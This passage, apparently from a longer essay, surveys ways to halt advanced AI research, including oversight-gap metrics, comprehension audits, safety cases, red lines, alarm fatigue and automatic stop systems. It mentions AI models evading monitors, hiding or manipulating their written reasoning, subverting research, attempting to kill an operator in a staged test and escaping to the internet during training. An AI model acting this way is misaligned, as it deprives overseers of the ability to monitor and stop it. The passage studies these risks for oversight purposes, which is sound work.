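Anthropic expects the plan to fail once models become much better than people at reasoning, because the models might find ways around the tests that no human tester would think of. The plan also works better if models reveal their thinking in written reasoning, an assumption that may already be weakening. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* (2026) reports that OpenAI's evaluations show models getting better at manipulating that reasoning and at working without it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote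 that the company's ability to rely on monitoring this reasoning was "progressively diminishing".

Developers can test the bumpers by asking colleagues who know how all of them work to build a deliberately misaligned model that gets past them. If the colleagues succeed, the bumpers need improving. If they fail, that is only weak evidence of safety, as it is when a monitor catches planted sabotage.

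### Warnings about the overseers

Bumpers look for faults in a model. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, look for signs that people are losing their grip on the research. They define an oversight gap, which is the difference between how much oversight a company's research needs and how much it gets, and propose 14 metrics that bear on automation, progress and this gap. An overseer could read several of them without following the research:

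- How much AI systems contribute to high-stakes decisions, such as which training runs to start.
- How researchers divide their time, including how much of it goes to checking AI work.
- What share of AI-written work turns out to have defects, broken down by how closely people reviewed it.
- How often AI systems try to subvert the research, and how seriously.
- Which actions AI systems may take without human approval.

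Chan and colleagues stress that the metrics work best in combination. If AI takes a larger part in high-stakes decisions and its work also shows more defects, an overseer has more reason to worry than if only one of these had changed. The easiest metric to collect is probably the list of permissions, because someone at the company must already have granted them. Counting defects takes the most effort, since staff have to label AI-written work and trace each defect back to it.

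The companies would collect the numbers, and Chan and colleagues expect them to share the sensitive ones only with auditors or governments. Nobody has said what should happen when a number gets worse. Bodkin and colleagues ask what value of such a metric would mean the risk is excessive, and they note that a count of defects rises only after they have got through. Without a threshold, an overseer who sees the metrics is not obliged to act. She could set one herself, for example by giving agents no new permissions in any quarter when the share of defective work has risen by half.

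### Halt unless people understand the work

Comprehension audits, which Bodkin and colleagues propose, test people instead of models or results. They resemble the oral examination for a doctorate and proceed in these steps:

1. **Selection.** Auditors with expert qualifications work inside the company for months and follow its research. They choose contributions to audit, such as a finished experiment or a change to the way the company trains its models. They pick some for their importance, some because people seem to have paid them little attention, and some at random.
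2. **Preparation.** The auditors study the code, the results and the records of decisions before telling anyone. They may use AI to learn, but they have to know the work well enough to question people about it.
3. **Examination.** The people responsible get short notice, so that they can't cram. In a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes they explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to analyze it or to compose answers, and they have to say when an answer rests on something they learned after finishing the work.
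4. **Grading.** The result is a pass, a conditional pass with improvements to make by a deadline, or a failure. For every important aspect, at least one person must give an adequate answer. One critical gap is enough for a failure.
5. **Pause.** After a failure, development of the contribution stops, and so does any release that depends on it, including internal use. Work resumes once the auditors have verified that the team has repaired the gap. The pause stays in force during an appeal, and a team that fails to hold the meeting in time is also put on hold.

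The standard is highest for how a system is built and how it behaves as software. Auditors expect good familiarity with the findings and their analysis. If an expert leaves, colleagues who want to extend an important system get about two months to learn it.

Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many randomly chosen audits a company would need for a given chance of finding at least one failure, using the formula that also governs spot checks:

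| Share of contributions that would fail | 50% chance | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

They suggest that 17 audits a quarter would be a modest number. If each took ninety minutes and four people attended, the meetings would take about 100 hours of researchers' time. The auditors' preparation is the larger burden, and few people are both independent and expert enough to do it.

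The table assumes that auditors never pass a team that should have failed. If they miss half of such teams, 17 audits find at least one failure 90% of the time instead of 99%. The audits measure how much understanding a company has lost, but a failed audit stops only the contribution audited. Suppose a company produces 1,000 contributions a quarter and nobody understands 250 of them. Seventeen random audits would find about four, and the other 246 would go ahead unless the company reacted by looking harder.

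An audit also can't show that the work is right, since a mathematician who has made a sign error might still explain his whole argument fluently. But understanding makes some faults easier to find, and people who expect an examination will probably read what their agents give them. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who felt accountable for decisions checked more and deferred less to automation.

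The hardest case for the rule is research that is correct but that nobody can understand. A company that applies the rule strictly would stop such research for good, however valuable it is. Bodkin and colleagues accept this for now, and hold that people must understand and approve AI systems' work on improving AI until somebody can make a strong case that the work is safe without that check. A company could keep more research within the rule by having its agents look for simpler methods, although these may perform worse.

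No company has tried these audits, and Bodkin and colleagues describe the grading rules as immature. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, but neither promise covers testing what staff understand. An evaluator who depends on a company for income or access may also hesitate to fail it.

### Halt unless somebody shows that it is safe

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already rely on safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, call the debate about using them for advanced AI "nascent". On September 28, 2026, eight days after an agent in training reached the internet, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any advanced reinforcement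 learning run continues. OpenAI said these documents should ideally amount to safety cases, which it described as an "aspirational north star".

卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. The training team argues that it has adequate safeguards in how it trains the model to behave, confines it and monitors it. Someone else then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissent report, to which the team must respond. The chief scientist and senior research and safety leaders review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors must have enough access to check the claims. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, the company must be ready to pause every affected run at once.

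The dissent report lets an overseer who can't follow the research see whether the team answered each objection. Goldman's novice could check this too, and both risk mistaking a fluent answer for a true one. The report would help her more if the dissenter named one measurement that would settle each objection, and the team had to take it.

The riskier a program is before anyone writes a safety case, the more convincing the case has to be. Suppose a program has a 10% chance of a serious fault, a miss is 20 times as bad as a needless halt, and staff can write a convincing case for 90% of sound programs. By the earlier rule, continuing makes sense only if a convincing case lowers the chance of a fault below about 5%. That happens only if staff could write such a case for no more than about 40% of faulty programs. If a miss is 100 times as bad, that share falls to about 8%. Nobody knows the real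 share, but a skilled team with good writing tools could probably produce a persuasive document about most faulty programs. Much of a safety case's value therefore depends on whether it must include evidence that would be hard to produce for a faulty program, such as results from tests that outsiders ran.

The company decides, since all the reviewers with a veto work for it. OpenAI proposes to hold the senior leader in charge of a run accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in performance reviews. This could make leaders more careful, but also more reluctant to report incidents.

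By November OpenAI was using safety cases, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledged that the new requirements slow its releases. The September guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company, a large gap that The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. The November policy partly fills this gap by requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. The blogger Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted that the September plan would be enough but thought that carrying it out in full would be "miles ahead" of existing practice.

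A demonstration of safety can also fail because it lacks a sound basis. A safety case combines many experiments into one judgment of risk, which is the fuzzy task that worried Bowkis and colleagues. OpenAI doubts that safety cases for AI can soon be as rigorous as those for aviation, because each new level of capability brings behavior that nobody predicted.

### Can an immature field read its own warnings?

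*Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues against relying on warnings at all. Its main example is OceanGate, a company that took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in a submersible with a carbon-fiber hull. When critics said the hull would fail, the company answered that its sensors would give warning. In January 2018 its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, objected that the hull could fail within milliseconds. He refused to authorize crewed tests until someone had scanned the hull for flaws, and the company fired him. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the hull's strain. Nobody at OceanGate treated this as an emergency. The submersible made a few more deep dives before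 it imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that with a mature theory of carbon-fiber hulls, OceanGate would have known which readings were dangerous. AI researchers have no such theory of how a model's aims will change as it becomes more capable, so Yudkowsky and Soares think companies won't know when to stop even if they have good measurements.

This is a strong objection to bumpers, which rest on the assumption that some known method would reveal a dangerous model in time. In 2025 Anthropic supported this assumption by saying it had seen essentially no natural case of misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. But Anthropic would probably not have seen a case that no test can catch.

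OceanGate could still have followed a useful rule without any theory. "If the strain changes permanently and we can't explain it, nobody dives until we have scanned the hull" requires only a sensor and a willingness to stop. An overseer of AI research can write similar rules about unexplained changes, and accept that some halts will turn out to be needless. But while engineers can scan a hull before deciding whether to dive again, she may have no equivalent test after halting an AI program over a strange result. Then she can only keep the program stopped or guess whether to restart it.

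### Red lines that drift from the danger

A red line is a condition that a company promises not to cross, or to stop at. Bodkin and colleagues cite a small 2026 survey of 25 AI researchers by Field, Douglas and Krueger. Fourteen rated automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, but researchers doubted that anyone could draw an effective red line for it. One of them said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the feared explosion in machine intelligence. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration shows the difficulty. It is about as concrete as such lines get, and AI could take over most of the company's research without crossing it.

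OpenAI faced the same problem in December 2026, when it proposed that companies should show adequate safeguards each time their models are about to cross an agreed capability level. Infocom reports that OpenAI wants to base the levels mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other tests. Perplexity is precise, and a company can compute it for any language model. But Infocom also reports that Pachocki accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous while its perplexity stayed the same. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's published values, because they come from the company's own code.

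Vague conditions track the danger more closely than concrete triggers do, but a company under pressure can interpret them as it likes. An overseer could combine the two by always halting when a concrete trigger is met and using her judgment only to add halts, never to cancel them. This would cause more needless halts than either method alone, but it would prevent people facing a deadline from avoiding a halt by arguing that the trigger doesn't apply.

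### Alarms that people ignore

A trigger for halting won't work if people have stopped taking it seriously. Yudkowsky and Soares describe how this happens with ambiguous signs, such as a model that tries to kill its operator in a staged experiment. Researchers can't tell whether the model is playing a role, so they are tempted to assume each time that it is. They may be right nearly every time, which makes the habit hard to break.

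The earlier example of weekly alarms shows how ignored alarms can change which rule is best. Halting whenever the first signal fired cost 2,090 over 10,000 weeks, and halting only when both signals fired cost 2,585. These figures assume that staff acted on every alarm. If staff ignore a random share of the first rule's alarms, its cost rises, and above about 26% the stricter rule costs less, provided that they always obey it. They may well find it easier to obey, because it sounds less than a sixth as often and most of its alarms are real. An overseer should therefore count how often staff dismiss alarms, and require stronger evidence before sounding one if staff have started to ignore them.

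Some warnings are too urgent for that. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law handles the power to stop machines, begins with the red button beside an escalator. This is about the simplest kind of stop, because the danger is visible and anyone may press the button. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and the steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. Riders had the information and authority they needed to stop the escalator, but they passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it, and he later died.

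One remedy is a stop that needs no human decision. A train's dead man's handle, for example, applies the brakes if the driver lets go. Under OpenAI's guidelines, a training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes a system that OpenAI introduced in November. Each research task has an identifier, and the software that runs the model must get permission from a central service called Control Room before it produces any output. A second model that monitors the training can signal Control Room to refuse, which stops output within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down or someone attacks it, every request fails until the service is working again. A comparable stop took about two and a half hours in September, when the automatic shutdown failed.

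These are OpenAI's own figures. Under the rule about unacknowledged alerts, a tired engineer can still acknowledge an alert and let the run continue, much as on-call staff did before the Hugging Face attack. Having the monitor stop the run automatically prevents this, but only for dangers the monitor can detect. It also means a false alarm can stop a run with nobody there to object. Perez notes that wrongly stopping an escalator can injure riders, and an agent stopped halfway through changing a database could leave it damaged. Developers therefore need to work out safe stopping points for each kind of task beforehand.

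Most AI systems have no arrangement like this for halting them. Perez had two language models from different companies classify about 1,400 incidents in which AI did harm. He kept 1,213 of them and found no stop in roughly 80%. Where a stop would have been possible, incidents involving agents or physical harm mostly lacked the technical means, while those involving economic or social harm mostly lacked the authority to order one. The two models may share errors, so the figures are approximate.

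### Rules that a company can rewrite

A halting rule set in advance must still be in force when its conditions are met. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the safety policies of leading AI companies and found that they set conditions for halting development if safeguards could not manage the risks. Anthropic had pledged not to continue development without adequate safeguards, but it changed its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

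Anthropic has still halted work several times since then, including the six-week delay to the start of training for its next models. So a company can stop without a pledge. But when it stops only because its leaders think it wise, outsiders have no promise to hold it to if those leaders later decide not to stop. The new condition is also hardest to meet when several companies are closely matched, which is when each is under the most pressure to hurry.

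OpenAI described the same pressure in December. According to Infocom, the company said its own halt had set it back against competitors, and it had halted without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards. It wants common rules so that careful companies are not at a disadvantage, but it left open how the rules would be enforced and what part governments would play. Bodkin and colleagues also think binding outside requirements would be the strongest protection for their audits.

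Governments have few such requirements. Perez examined 40 laws, policies and guidelines on AI in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding rules about stopping a system, and none fully sets out who coordinates a stop, what evidence people must preserve or when the system may run again.

The United States stopped two models in June 2026 without any such law. The Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, three days after Fable 5's public release. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a demonstrated way around the safeguards but disclosed no specific finding about national security, and Anthropic argued that the problem was narrow and already known. Access returned in stages and was complete by July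 1, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the demonstrated method, which officials could check without understanding how the model worked.
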